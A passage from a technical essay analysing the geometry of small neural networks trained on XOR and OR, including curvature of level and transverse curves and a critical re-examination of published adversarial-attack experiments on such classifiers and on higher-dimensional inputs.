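where γ(t) is the position on the curve at time t. The output then changes at the rate g₁g₂ − g₂g₁ = 0. A computer follows the curve in short steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. To trace a transverse curve, it uses (g₁, g₂) as the direction instead.

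In this equation, the speed equals the length of the gradient, so a curve barely moves where the output is flat. Dividing by the gradient's length gives a constant speed, except at a singular point, where the gradient is zero and has no direction.

Straight steps also drift off the true curve wherever it bends. Near the centre of a cross-shaped XOR boundary, a step of length s at a distance r from the centre moves z towards zero by a fraction s²/r² of its value. With steps of 0.01, this is 1% per step at a distance of 0.1 but 25% at a distance of 0.02, so the traced curve drifts towards the decision boundary. A small correction along the gradient after each step prevents this by restoring the original value of z.

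The meaning of the distance between traced curves depends on how the curves were chosen. On a contour map with equal steps in N, crowded curves indicate a steep output, but curves traced from evenly spaced starting points can be just as crowded where the output is flat.

### Straight curves for OR and a saddle for XOR

For OR, Tron and colleagues found level curves that look like straight, parallel lines. They note that a plain weighted sum of the inputs would give exactly straight lines. An OR network with the widest possible margins would have an L-shaped boundary, so the nearly straight curves suggest that their network learned something close to a single dividing line.

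For XOR, the level curves bend around a singular point near (0.5, 0.5). A simple formula explains the pattern. Let u = x₁ − 0.5 and v = x₂ − 0.5 be the distances from the two centre lines, counted as negative to the left of or below them, and let

z = −c·u·v

with c a positive constant. This function is zero on both centre lines, positive in the quarters of the square that contain (0,1) and (1,0), and negative in the other two. Its graph is a saddle, which rises from the centre towards the corners with label 1 and falls towards the corners with label 0. The expression x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, which equals XOR at the corners, is exactly 0.5 − 2uv. In the hand-made four-unit network, expanding the sigmoids around the centre gives a saddle with c ≈ 10.5.

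The gradient of z is (−cv, −cu). Its length is cr, where r is the distance from the centre, so the centre is a singular point. The level curves are the hyperbolas uv = constant, and the transverse curves are the hyperbolas u² − v² = constant.

Curvature is the angle, in radians, through which a curve turns per unit of length. A circle of radius r has curvature 1/r. For the saddle, at a point whose direction from the centre makes an angle θ with the horizontal centre line,

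- the level curve has curvature |sin 2θ|/r
- the transverse curve has curvature |cos 2θ|/r

On the diagonals of the square, the level curves therefore bend as sharply as a circle of radius r, while the transverse curves don't bend. On the centre lines, it is the other way round.

The saddle only approximates a sigmoid network, and the approximation gets worse away from the centre. The table compares the saddle with exact values for the four-unit network.

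| Distance from the centre | Saddle, 1/r | Level curve on a diagonal | Transverse curve on a centre line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 18.6 | 21.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 7.5 | 12.8 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 2.0 | 9.4 |

Singular points take up no area in such a picture. *Manifold Learning via Foliations and Knowledge Transfer* (Tron and Fioresi, 2024) shows that for classifiers with ReLU units they lie in a set of measure zero, which in the plane means zero area. *The geometry of neural networks* (Tron, 2025) proves that for the usual architectures, the places where the geometry breaks down are nowhere dense, so every patch of input space contains a smaller patch without any. A single point can still affect a large region. In the saddle model, at any point within 0.2 of the centre, moving around the centre turns the gradient's direction by more than 5 radians per unit of length. That disc covers an eighth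 of the unit square.

### Drawing the curvature

The exact curvatures come from the first and second derivatives of the output. Write N₁₁, N₁₂ and N₂₂ for the second derivatives and G = √(g₁² + g₂²) for the length of the gradient. Then

- level curve: |N₁₁g₂² − 2N₁₂g₁g₂ + N₂₂g₁²| / G³
- transverse curve: |N₁₂(g₁² − g₂²) + (N₂₂ − N₁₁)g₁g₂| / G³

Using z in place of N throughout gives the same values, because z and N have the same level curves.

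Tron and colleagues use finite differences instead. They take a step of 10⁻⁶ along the gradient, measure the angle the gradient turns through, and divide it by 10⁻⁶ to get the curvature of the transverse curve. They get the angle from its sine, using a cross product, because the cosine of a tiny angle is too close to 1. If the curvature is 0.01, for example, the angle is 10⁻⁸ and its cosine differs from 1 by 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is lost to rounding even in double precision.

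Their curvature map for XOR shows the curvature of the transverse curves, which they describe as highest around (0.5, 0.5) and "also on the diagonals". The saddle model also predicts the highest curvature at the centre, but it predicts no transverse curvature on the diagonals. This prediction doesn't depend on the exact shape of the saddle. If swapping the two inputs leaves a network's output unchanged, the gradient at any point of the diagonal x₁ = x₂ must lie along that diagonal or be zero. The diagonal is then a transverse curve, and it is straight. XOR has a similar symmetry about the other diagonal.

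The difference has several possible explanations. The trained network may be far from symmetric, or the description may fit the level curves, which do bend most on the diagonals. The map also shows signed curvature, which may matter. In the saddle model, the transverse curvature is positive to the left and right of the centre and negative above and below it. The diagonals would then stand out as the borders between positive and negative areas, even though the curvature on them is zero. Rerunning the code for the journal version (Tron, Couëllan and Puechmorel, 2024, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks Through Canonical Riemannian Foliations*) could show which explanation is right. According to the copy of its notes at Ecosyste.ms, the code has separate options for plotting level curves, transverse curves and curvature for XOR and OR.

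The sign depends on the direction of the small step. A routine that computes eigenvectors may return either of two opposite directions, so the sign can change randomly across the map. Taking the direction from the gradient avoids this.

The highest value on a curvature map is not very informative, because 1/r has no upper limit. For the saddle, a 40-by-40 grid of points over the unit square gives a maximum transverse curvature of about 20. A 41-by-41 grid gives 40, and one of its points falls on the centre, where the curvature is undefined. Maps are comparable only if they use the same grid and cut off extreme values at the same limit.

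High curvature doesn't mean high sensitivity either. Near the saddle's centre, the curvature grows as 1/r, where r is the distance from the centre, while the gradient shrinks in proportion to r. A very small move from the brightest spot on the curvature map therefore hardly changes the output.

### A band has no curvature

If the boundary is a pure band, the output depends on only one combination of the inputs, such as x₁ + x₂. The gradient then always lies along the same line, the level curves are straight and parallel, and so are the transverse curves. Both curvatures are zero wherever the gradient is nonzero. In the middle of the band, the gradient is zero along a line instead of at a single point.

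The bent curves of Tron and colleagues show that their network did not learn a pure band. But XOR doesn't require curvature, since a network with two parallel hidden units can classify all four corners correctly without any. A method that relies on curvature would have none to use in such a network.

A network that is almost a pure band can produce misleading numbers. Along the middle of the band in solution #1 of Yang and colleagues, the gradient of z shrinks to about 0.004, and its direction turns by 90° over a distance of about 0.0002. The level curves there have a curvature of about 10,000, although they look straight everywhere else. Most grids would miss this strip, and a point that fell inside it would appear as an isolated bright dot. The exact figures are unreliable because the printed weights are rounded. Leaving out points where the gradient is nearly zero removes such artefacts.

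### Enlarged areas and a withdrawn curvature map

The volume element describes the hidden layer, not the output. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues coded the inputs as −1 and +1 and calculated the volume element repeatedly during training on their grid, which ran from −1.5 to 1.5. They drew the decision boundary over each map. In their XOR networks with two hidden units, training enlarged areas near the boundaries, as it did in their other tasks. This is only a tendency, and solution #2 of Yang and colleagues is a partial exception.

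Networks with 10 to 500 hidden units gave very different pictures. As the width increased, the maps became more regular and more nearly circular around the centre, although the networks still learned XOR. The theory for infinitely wide networks with random weights predicts this symmetry, because the volume element then depends only on the distance r from the centre. For hidden units that use the error function, an S-shaped curve similar to the sigmoid, and for weights and biases with variance 1, the formula of Zavatone-Veth and colleagues makes the volume element proportional to

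1/(3 + 2r²)

In their coding, the corners are at r² = 2, so before any training the volume element is 7/3 (about 2.3) times as large at the centre as at the corners. The lines of a cross-shaped XOR boundary also meet at the centre, so a bright spot there is not evidence that a wide network has learned to enlarge areas near its boundary. Dividing the trained map by the map at the start of training would isolate the effect of training.

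Zavatone-Veth and colleagues also mapped the intrinsic curvature of the hidden layer. This curvature measures how the area of a small disc, with distances taken among the hidden values, differs from that of a flat disc of the same radius. It is different from the bending of level curves, and it is zero everywhere when the network has only two hidden units.

An earlier paper, *Training shapes the curvature of shallow neural network representations* (Zavatone-Veth, Rubinfien and Pehlevan, 2022), plotted the curvature of a trained XOR network with two hidden units and showed it varying across the plane. It concluded that training reduces curvature along decision boundaries. The later study found that automatic differentiation had consistently overestimated the curvature, and it withdrew those values as unreliable. The true curvature of the two-unit network is zero, so every nonzero value in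 the XOR map was numerical error.

The later study used an explicit formula for the curvature instead. It also checked that automatic differentiation gives correct volume elements, so the finding about enlarged areas was unaffected.

Curvature is harder to calculate because its formula divides by the square of det g, which is tiny where the hidden units are saturated. At the corner (0,1) in solution #2, det g is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ and its square about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, so even a very small error in the numerator can cause a large error in the curvature. This probably contributed to the problem, which the study describes only as "numerical issues". The two-unit network is a good test for any program that calculates curvature, because its curvature should be zero everywhere.

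### XOR, AND and OR on a torus

In XOR, flipping either input always flips the answer, so a hidden-layer map can't show whether the network enlarges areas because an input changes from 0 to 1 or because the answer changes. Brandon and colleagues separated these explanations by also training networks on OR and on AND, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. In OR, for example, flipping one input doesn't change the answer if the other is already 1.

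The experiments used two kinds of input, points in a plane and pairs of angles, with each angle counting as 0 or 1 as described earlier. Two angles that each run around a circle form a torus, the surface of a ring. The network received four numbers, the cosine and sine of each angle, and had four hidden tanh units. The maps show the trace of the metric instead of the volume element. The trace is the sum of the squared stretching in two perpendicular directions, so unlike the volume element, it is large even if the hidden layer stretches the inputs in only one direction.

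For AND and OR, the hidden layer stretched the inputs wherever one of them changed between 0 and 1, but the output changed quickly only where the answer changed. A bright line on a hidden-layer map therefore isn't necessarily a decision boundary, and an attacker who moves an input across it may not change the network's answer.

Some of the stretching on the torus comes from the way the angles enter the network. When an angle counts as 1 between 0 and π, its sine alone determines the answer, and the trained networks barely used the cosine. The sine changes fastest at 0 and π, where the input switches between 0 and 1. Brandon and colleagues also analysed a linear network, with no sigmoid or tanh units, trained on AND. Even this network shows stretching where both angles are at a switching point, because the learned part of its metric has a trace proportional to cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ after training.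 A linear network stretches the plane equally everywhere, so the similar pattern they found with plane inputs is better evidence that the hidden units create the stretching.

Ignoring the cosines also folds each circle flat. The folds lie at the centres of the classes, where the sine is 1 or −1. The calculated intrinsic curvature grows without limit at these folds, so in this case the high curvature is far from the decision boundary.

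Brandon and colleagues compared XOR networks with one and two hidden layers, which performed about equally well. The two-layer network did the rounding in its first hidden layer and XOR in its second. In the one-layer network, the hidden layer's sensitivity rose and fell repeatedly across the boundaries, which made its map harder to read.

The size of the starting weights affected the hidden-layer maps even more. With 100 hidden units and small starting weights, the networks again ignored the cosines, and the intrinsic curvature had clear peaks at the class centres. With large starting weights, the hidden layer was mostly flat, with small peaks in random places. In both cases, the output maps showed high sensitivity near the boundaries. When Brandon and colleagues left a square region of the torus out of the training data, only the networks with small starting weights classified points there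 correctly.

The two kinds of network were equally robust to noise in the angles, despite their different hidden layers. But when Brandon and colleagues placed the torus in a higher-dimensional space and added noise in every direction, the networks with small starting weights made fewer errors, and their advantage grew with the number of dimensions. They had learned to ignore directions that don't affect the answer, and a map over only the two angles doesn't include those directions.

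Adding noise to the angles during training made the output change more gradually near the boundaries. This is the correct response to noisy inputs, because a point close to a boundary could have come from either side. The intrinsic curvature at the class centres fell as the noise increased and eventually became negative. The outputs closely matched the probabilities that Brandon and colleagues calculated for a simplified problem with one angle. In that calculation, the probability at the original boundary is exactly 0.5 at every noise level. Training with this noise can therefore make a sensitivity map look much smoother without widening any margin.

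## Does following the curvature make attacks on the XOR network stronger?

Tron and colleagues split an attack into two steps and recalculate the direction halfway, so that the path can follow a bending transverse curve. On XOR, the two-step attack fooled the network more often than a single straight step with the same budget. But most of its advantage near the centre of the square probably arises because the straight attack has to use its whole budget, even after it has crossed the boundary.

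### The one-step attack

Zhao and colleagues look for the move of a fixed Euclidean length that changes the output probabilities most. For a small move, the best direction is the eigenvector of the Fisher metric G with the largest eigenvalue, and the one-step attack moves the full budget ε along it.

Zhao and colleagues move along the eigenvector in the calculated direction if that raises the network's loss, and in the opposite direction otherwise. Tron and colleagues try both directions and choose the one that gives the original class the lower probability. The two rules can differ for a point in a narrow band, where moving either way may take the point out of its class. The first rule then keeps whichever direction the eigenvector routine happened to return.

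On XOR, the eigenvector lies along the input gradient, so the one-step attack is an ordinary gradient step.

### The two-step attack

The first version, from 2022, was called the dog-leg attack, after a method of the same name in numerical optimisation. The algorithm in the 2024 version works as follows:

1. Calculate G at the starting point and move a distance μ along its leading eigenvector, choosing the direction as above. In the experiments, μ is 60% of ε.
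2. Calculate G again at the new point and find its leading eigenvector.
3. If this eigenvector makes an angle of more than 90° with the first step, reverse it.
4. Move the remaining distance, ε − μ, along it.

On XOR, this amounts to two gradient steps, except that step 3 can make the second one go downhill. Zhao and colleagues had already tried recalculating the direction, repeating their attack with a new eigenvector each time. They had also used binary search to find the shortest successful step, which avoids overshooting.

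### What the curvature tensor adds

Tron and colleagues derive the second step from a more general problem. They want the point within the budget that is furthest from the start in Fisher distance, which is the Fisher length of the shortest path, or geodesic, between two inputs. Finding that point exactly requires solving a differential equation many times, so they approximate the geodesic with two straight pieces.

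To see how the first step v affects the second step w, they use normal coordinates, in which geodesics from the starting point are straight lines. The squared Fisher length of w, measured at the end of v, is then approximately

‖w‖² + ⅓ wᵀR_v w

where both w and its length are expressed in normal coordinates. The matrix R_v combines v with the Riemann curvature tensor, which describes how a space differs from flat space. On a sphere of radius 1, for example, a first step of length s multiplies the squared length of a sideways second step by about 1 − s²/3. A second step straight ahead keeps its length.

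Maximising this expression while keeping v + w within the budget gives an equation with an unknown multiplier that would have to be found numerically. Tron and colleagues simplify the problem by limiting w to the length ε − μ, and the best w is then an eigenvector. Their algorithm doesn't calculate the tensor, because recalculating G at the halfway point already accounts for the change in the metric.

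In the XOR network, the tensor term is zero. G has only one sensitive direction, so the geometry it measures is one-dimensional, and a curve has no intrinsic curvature because distances along it don't reveal whether it bends. The second step turns because the transverse curve bends within the flat input plane. Tron and colleagues call this bending extrinsic curvature when they calculate it for XOR. Their experiment can therefore show that the turning of the gradient matters, but it can't test the formula with the curvature tensor.

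### The XOR experiment

Tron and colleagues attacked their eight-unit XOR network from 5,000 random points, with budgets from 0 to 0.5, and compared the fooling rates. They ran this test once with points from the whole square and once with points from the central square, where both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6.

The two-step attack did better in both tests at budgets the paper calls reasonable, and its advantage was larger near the centre. The paper's explanation is that a straight step near the centre often crosses into the opposite corner's region, which has the same label. In the central square, the fooling rates of both attacks collapsed at budgets just above 0.1.

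The size of the advantage is uncertain because it is unclear what Tron and colleagues mean by a "point". They put the advantage at "almost one point" at the peak for the central square and half a point for the whole square, but they don't give the XOR rates in a table. A point normally means one percentage point, which would be 50 of the 5,000 attacked inputs. If each attack had its own random sample, a gap that small would be about the size of the sampling error. But they may mean a tenth, since fooling rates run from 0 to 1 and the axis for the central square is marked in tenths. The advantage would then be almost 10 percentage points for the central square and about 5 for the whole square. The model calculation below gives a gap of seven or eight percentage points, which fits the second reading better.

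The 2022 version of the experiment used 150 hidden units and put 80% of the budget into the first step. In that version, the two-step attacks tended to be stronger, "at least for the smallest budgets".

### A worked example

Both attacks can be worked out by hand on the saddle z = −c·u·v, which approximates an XOR network near the centre of the square. Here u and v are the distances from the two centre lines, and the network predicts class 1 where z is positive. Both attacks start at (0.05, 0.04), which is (0.55, 0.54) in the original coordinates, and have a budget of 0.1. There z is −0.0020c, so the class is 0.

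The gradient is (−cv, −cu), so the uphill direction is −(0.04, 0.05) divided by its length, or (−0.625, −0.781). A straight step of 0.1 ends at (−0.012, −0.038). Both coordinates are now negative, so their product is positive again and the class is still 0.

The two-step attack first moves 0.06 in the same direction, to (0.013, −0.007). The uphill direction there, (0.480, −0.877), is within 90° of the first step, so the attack keeps it and moves another 0.04, to (0.032, −0.042). The coordinates have opposite signs, so the class is now 1. In the hand-made four-unit network with a cross-shaped boundary, both attacks end within about 0.001 of these points in each coordinate.

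The table compares these with other ways of using the budget.

| Move | End point (u, v) | z/c | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0.050, 0.040) | −0.0020 | 0 |
| straight, 0.1 | (−0.012, −0.038) | −0.0005 | 0 |
| straight, stopped at 0.066 | (0.009, −0.011) | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 0.06, then 0.04 in a new direction | (0.032, −0.042) | 0.0013 | 1 |
| along the transverse curve, 0.1 | (0.056, −0.047) | 0.0026 | 1 |
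| to the highest output within 0.1 | (0.095, −0.049) | 0.0047 | 1 |

The straight path enters class 1 after 0.051 and leaves it after 0.080, so the first step of the two-step attack, at 0.06, fools the network without recalculating the direction. The second step takes the point further into class 1, whereas continuing straight takes it out again. Recalculating does help, since no point on the straight path has a z above 0.0001c.

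Following the transverse curve exactly isn't the best strategy either. The curve takes the steepest direction at every point, but some of its length goes into bending. The attacker's limit applies to the straight-line distance from start to end, so a direct move to (0.095, −0.049) uses no more of that limit and raises z almost twice as far above zero.

The Fisher distance doesn't favour the transverse curve in this network. With one output, it depends only on the output values at the two ends, so the original problem amounts to finding the point in the disc whose output differs most from the starting output. Here that point lies in the other direction, deeper in class 0, because z can fall by 0.0114c within the budget but rise by only 0.0067c. The rule for choosing the sign prevents the attack from going that way.

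### Overshooting the boundary

The same model explains why the fooling rates collapse. Let r be the distance of the starting point from the centre, and let t be the smaller of |u| and |v| divided by the larger. A straight step changes the class only if its length is between r·t and r/t. For the point above, r is 0.064 and t is 0.8, so the length must be between 0.051 and 0.080. On a diagonal of the square, t is 1 and no length works, because the step goes straight through the centre into the opposite quarter, which has the same class.

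A larger budget therefore helps at first and then does harm. Averaging over the central square gives the following approximate fooling rates.

| Attack in the saddle model | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| straight step of full length | 72% | 36% |
| two steps, as in the published algorithm | 80% | 45% |
| two steps, the second always towards the other class | 91% | 93% |
| straight step that may stop early | 94% | 100% |

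The success rate of the full straight step peaks at about 73% near a budget of 0.09, which agrees with the collapse that Tron and colleagues saw just above 0.1. The attack fails when the point ends up in a region with its original label. Tron and colleagues attribute the collapse to the attacked points leaving the central square, but leaving it does not by itself make the attack fail.

If the straight attack can stop early, it beats the published two-step attack at both budgets without using curvature. Stopping early would also help the two-step attack, raising its success rate at a budget of 0.1 to about 95%, one percentage point above the straight attack's. Most of the two-step attack's original advantage in this model therefore comes from reducing the damage of overshooting.

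The algorithm's third step, which reverses a backward-pointing eigenvector, causes further failures. Suppose the budget in the worked example is 0.13 instead of 0.1. The first step, now 0.078 long, ends at (0.001, −0.021), which is in class 1. The uphill direction there makes an angle of more than 90° with the first step, so the algorithm reverses it and moves downhill to (−0.051, −0.018), back in class 0. An uphill move would have ended at (0.053, −0.024), still in class 1. The two-step attack therefore fails with a budget of 0.13, even though it succeeds from the same starting point with 0.1.

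The rule makes sense for an attacker who wants to keep moving away from the start, but it doesn't check whether the second step makes the original class less probable. Replacing it with the sign test from the first step would be a small change, and in the saddle model it raises the fooling rate at a budget of 0.2 from 45% to 93%.

These percentages apply only to the saddle. A trained network may have a gap at the centre, where the saddle's boundary lines cross, and its gradients change differently further out. Overshooting should matter less at small budgets over the whole square, because many points there are close to only one boundary line.

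### Do both attacks move equally far?

A comparison is fair only if both attacks have the same budget. In the published algorithm, the two steps have lengths μ and ε − μ, so the path has length ε. The distance from start to end is at most ε and is smaller whenever the path bends. In the worked example, this distance is 0.084, versus 0.1 for the straight step. This difference doesn't explain the result, because a straight step of 0.084 also fails.

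Tron and colleagues use a different rule in a proposition about approximating the second step for XOR, where they scale that step so that the squares of the two step lengths add up to ε². Their 2023 poster also limits the sum of the squares. Under this rule, a first step of 0.6ε allows a second step of 0.8ε, for a total of 1.4ε if the path is straight. In the worked example, the point would end up 0.117 from the start, 17% over the budget.

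The 2024 experiment refers to the algorithm, so the step lengths should add up correctly. The notes to the code at Ecosyste.ms confirm that the first step is 60% of the total budget but don't give the length of the second. The program can save the attack vectors, so anyone who reruns it can measure them.

The 2022 results need more caution. That experiment also tested an approximate attack, which estimates the second direction from the curvature at the starting point and uses the rule with squares. Its steps of 0.8ε and 0.6ε again add up to 1.4ε. The printed formula also turns the second step only by the angle the gradient turns over a tiny distance, and doesn't scale that angle up to the length of the first step. If the code did the same, the approximate attack was almost a straight step 40% longer than the budget allows. Throughout, it fooled the network only slightly less often than the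 version that recalculated G.

### A fairer test

Tron repeated in his 2025 thesis that the curvature of transverse curves can improve attacks. A better test on XOR would compare four attacks from the same starting points: a straight step and a two-step path, each with and without early stopping. If recalculating the direction itself helps, the two-step attack should still be stronger when both can stop early. Measuring the actual distance moved would rule out a difference in budget, and repeating the test on networks trained from different random weights would show how much the result varies.

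Networks with straight transverse curves provide a useful check. If an XOR network has learned a pure band, the published algorithm's second step continues in the same direction as the first, so both attacks end at the same point for every budget. The attacks should also nearly agree on the OR network of Tron and colleagues, whose level curves are almost straight. A clear advantage for the two-step attack on either network would suggest an error in the step lengths.

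Testing ReLU networks can separate the effect of smooth bending from that of sudden turns. Inside each flat piece of a ReLU network, the gradient keeps the same direction, so the two attacks can differ only if the first step crosses into another piece. Any advantage would therefore come from the creases between pieces. Tron's thesis defence slides show the transverse curves of one XOR network with ReLU units and another with GeLU units, a smooth alternative.

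## What does a two-input network leave out?

An attacker can change only two numbers in the input to a two-input network, compared with 784 in a 28 by 28 image. With that many inputs, tiny changes can add up to a large change in the output. Extra inputs also add weights, some of which training may never adjust. The extra inputs may also give the network an easier way to predict the label than computing XOR.

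### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that a classifier only needs to be roughly linear and have many inputs to be easy to fool. Take a weighted sum of n inputs and let the attacker change each input by at most ε. As in the plane, the best attack changes every input by the full ε in whichever direction helps, so the sum rises by

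ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

With ε = 0.1 and weights of size 1, this is 0.2 for two inputs and 78.4 for 784.

The comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat, because ordinary inputs also produce larger sums when there are more of them. A fairer comparison keeps the Euclidean length of the weight vector at 1, so that n equal weights are 1/√n each. The attack then shifts the sum by ε√n, which is 0.14 for two inputs and 2.8 for the image's 784. Random noise that moves each input up or down by ε typically shifts the sum by only about ε, for any n. The attack therefore shifts the sum 1.4 times as far as typical noise with two inputs and 28 times as far with 784.

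With ε = 0.25, the attack of Goodfellow and colleagues fooled one of their networks on 89.4% of images of handwritten digits. Training with random noise of the same size only reduced the error to 86.2%, while training on attacked images reduced it to 17.9%.

The argument depends on how one measures the attacker's budget. With a fixed Euclidean budget ε, the largest possible shift in the weighted sum is ε times the Euclidean norm of the weight vector, and this formula does not include the number of inputs.

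For a linear classifier the argument is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s, and its error rose from 1.6% to 99% under attack. They expected other networks to behave similarly because designers keep them close to linear. Even sigmoid networks are usually tuned to stay out of saturation. The trained XOR networks above don't fit that description, since their hidden units are well into saturation at the corners. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) also object that attacks that take many small steps work better than one-step attacks, which suggests that curvature matters. They describe Tanay and Griffin's rival explanation, in which the boundary tilts until it lies close to the data along directions in which the data hardly vary. The extreme case is an input that doesn't vary at all.

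### XOR with inputs that never change

Suppose a sigmoid network has d inputs, and that the training data are the four XOR corners with the other d − 2 inputs always set to 0. For one training point, the gradient of the loss L with respect to the weight from input k to hidden unit j is

∂L/∂wⱼₖ = (∂L/∂z) · vⱼ · hⱼ(1 − hⱼ) · xₖ

where z is the output unit's weighted sum, vⱼ is the unit's outgoing weight and hⱼ is its value. If xₖ is 0 at every training point, this gradient is always 0, and the weight keeps its random starting value however long training lasts. The frozen weights don't affect the other weights either, because they only ever multiply zeros. The network therefore learns exactly the same function of x₁ and x₂ as it would without the extra inputs.

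A network with d inputs still responds when an attacker changes the d − 2 extra inputs. The slope of z with respect to extra input k is the sum of vⱼhⱼ(1 − hⱼ)wⱼₖ over the hidden units. If the starting weights have mean 0 and standard deviation τ, each slope is a random number with standard deviation τA, where A is the square root of the sum of (vⱼhⱼ(1 − hⱼ))². Over all the extra inputs, the gradient has a Euclidean length of about τA√(d − 2). The sum of its absolute values, which matters when the attack is limited by its largest change to any one input, is about 0.8τA(d − 2).

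| Starting weights | Sensitivity, Euclidean budget | Sensitivity, largest-coordinate budget |
|---|---|---|
| fixed scale | grows as √d | grows as d |
| variance 1/d | levels off | grows as √d |

In Solution #1 of Yang and colleagues, the two-unit network from earlier sections, an attacker has to lower the first hidden unit's weighted sum by about 2.3 to flip the corner (0,0). That unit's two trained weights have a Euclidean length of 8.56 and absolute values that sum to 12.1. If the frozen weights have length F and absolute sum S, the margin, or smallest successful move, is about 2.3/√(8.56² + F²) by the Euclidean measure and 2.3/(12.1 + S) by the largest-coordinate measure. In the table, the fixed scale means weights drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, as in the recipe above.

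| Inputs | Euclidean, fixed scale | Euclidean, variance 1/d | Largest coordinate, fixed scale | Largest coordinate, variance 1/d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.038 | 0.11 |
| 784 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.0057 | 0.063 |
| 10,000 | 0.039 | 0.27 | 0.00046 | 0.023 |

With a variance of 1/d, the frozen weights have a total length of about 1, which is too small compared with 8.56 to change the Euclidean margin much. The margin measured by the largest change to any one input shrinks to a third of its original size at 784 inputs, or to about one thirty-third with the fixed scale. These figures assume that the extra inputs can go below 0. If they can't, only about half of them are useful to the attacker.

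XOR doesn't depend on the extra inputs, so a prediction that flips when only those inputs change is a mistake, whichever rule we use to label the plane.

A weight penalty removes the problem if training lasts long enough. If the penalty is λ times the sum of squared weights and the step size is η, each update multiplies a frozen weight by 1 − 2ηλ. With the recipe's step size of 0.5 and penalty of 10⁻⁴, the frozen weights fall to 0.7% of their starting values after 50,000 epochs. If the trained weights did not change, the margin would rise back from 0.0057 to about 0.16. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues trained for 2,000 epochs with a step size of 0.02 and momentum. With those settings, the frozen weights would lose less than a tenth of their size.

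### What one can prove about low-dimensional data

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) turns the same observation into a theorem. The data lie on a linear subspace, such as a plane through the origin, that leaves ℓ of the d dimensions unused. The network has m hidden ReLU units and no biases. Training changes only the first layer, which starts from random weights with variance 1/d. Each output weight stays fixed at 1/√m or −1/√m.

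With high probability, the gradient in the unused directions provably has norm at least √(kℓ/(2md)), where k is the number of hidden units active at the point, m is the total number of hidden units, ℓ is the number of unused dimensions, and d is the input dimension. If half the units are active and nearly all dimensions are unused, this bound is about 0.5.

A large gradient alone doesn't guarantee that an attack succeeds, so they also construct one. Its Euclidean length is at most

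8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ)

where N(x) is the network's output before any sigmoid and k′ counts the active units whose output weights oppose the current prediction. The direction of the attack is the same for every input on the subspace, and only the length has to change. The proof needs many more unused dimensions than hidden units. For a network with four units, it needs over 900.

The result matters most when the inputs are long. If every entry of an input is about 1, its length is about √d, while the output at the points closest to the boundary grows far more slowly with d, so the attack becomes tiny relative to the input as d increases. But the constants are large. If |N(x)| is 1 and a quarter of the units count towards k′, the guaranteed length is about 45, which is longer than an input with 784 entries of size 1, whose length is 28. The bound is not useful for XOR corners padded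 with zeros, which stay the same distance apart however large d is.

The remedies shrink the weights in the unused directions, which training otherwise leaves at their starting values. Starting with a variance of about 1/d² instead of 1/d reduces the gradient in those directions to at most 1/√d, and a weight penalty shrinks it with every step. Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights on points from a 28-dimensional sphere inside a 784-dimensional space, and on digits reduced to 32 dimensions. Attacks in the unused directions had to be larger, while attacks within the data's own subspace hardly changed.

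Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that this weakness would disappear if training ran to convergence. The trained weights of such a ReLU network grow without limit, so the frozen ones eventually become negligible. But the growth is roughly logarithmic in training time, so halving the frozen weights' share requires squaring the number of steps. Haldar and colleagues accept that the effect matters in practice, where training always stops early, but they don't consider it the main cause.

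In a model where each cluster of data has a small random offset in the otherwise unused dimensions, the network learns to use these offsets, so its vulnerability to attack remains after full training and doesn't depend on the starting weights. As the number of unused dimensions grows, the largest change needed in any one input goes to 0, while the Euclidean length of the attack levels off. The embedded XOR network with variance 1/d follows the same pattern for a different reason.

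### A redundant third input

In *One Bit Matters*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2018) add an irrelevant input to a network that computes Boolean equality, the opposite of XOR. They start from weights that are correct for two inputs and connect the third input to both hidden units. Each new weight can be −1, 0 or 1, which gives nine combinations. Only the combination with both new weights set to 0 produces no errors.

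For the other eight weight combinations, they report four or six wrong answers out of the eight possible input triples. The counts of six are puzzling because the third input's weights have no effect when that input is 0, so the network should still get those four triples right and make at most four errors. The same test on the hard-step XOR network from the first section, with its OR and NAND units, gives between one and three errors for every combination except the one with two zeros, so the conclusion holds even if the reported counts are wrong.

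Wang and colleagues also prove that if a network's features keep all the input's information about the label, adversarial examples can exist only if the features contain redundant information. This condition is weak. When the input determines the label, the features need to encode only the label, so any hidden layer that also records where a point lies within its class contains redundant information. A two-input XOR network meets the condition even though both inputs are relevant.

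### Changing a few inputs by a lot

An attacker can also change only a few inputs, each by as much as necessary. Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) argue in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* that changing about m inputs is enough to move between any two of m classes, however many inputs there are.

Shamir and colleagues' reasoning is easiest to follow with all but m inputs held fixed. A ReLU network is then a piecewise linear map from m inputs to m class scores. Within one linear piece, the attacker can usually invert the map to find the input change that produces a desired change in the scores. By repeating this from piece to piece, the attacker can steer the scores towards those of any chosen target. One additional input lets the attacker get past places where the path would otherwise be blocked. On a digit network with ten classes, Shamir and colleagues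 turned a 7 into each of the other digits by changing the same 11 of its 784 pixels, but they found no such attack with 10 pixels.

They also studied spaces divided by hyperplanes, the many-dimensional equivalent of lines. With 20 hyperplanes, an attacker who can change only one input typically needs about a million inputs to choose from to move between two given regions. If the attacker can change two inputs, a few hundred to choose from are enough, because they form so many pairs.

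On XOR, changing one input from 0 to 1 changes the answer, but that one input is half of the network's input. In the digit example, the 11 changed pixels are 1.4% of the image. However, the analysis assumes that inputs can take any value, so some of the changed pixels may be far outside the normal range. It also relies on the linear pieces of ReLU networks and doesn't carry over directly to sigmoid units.

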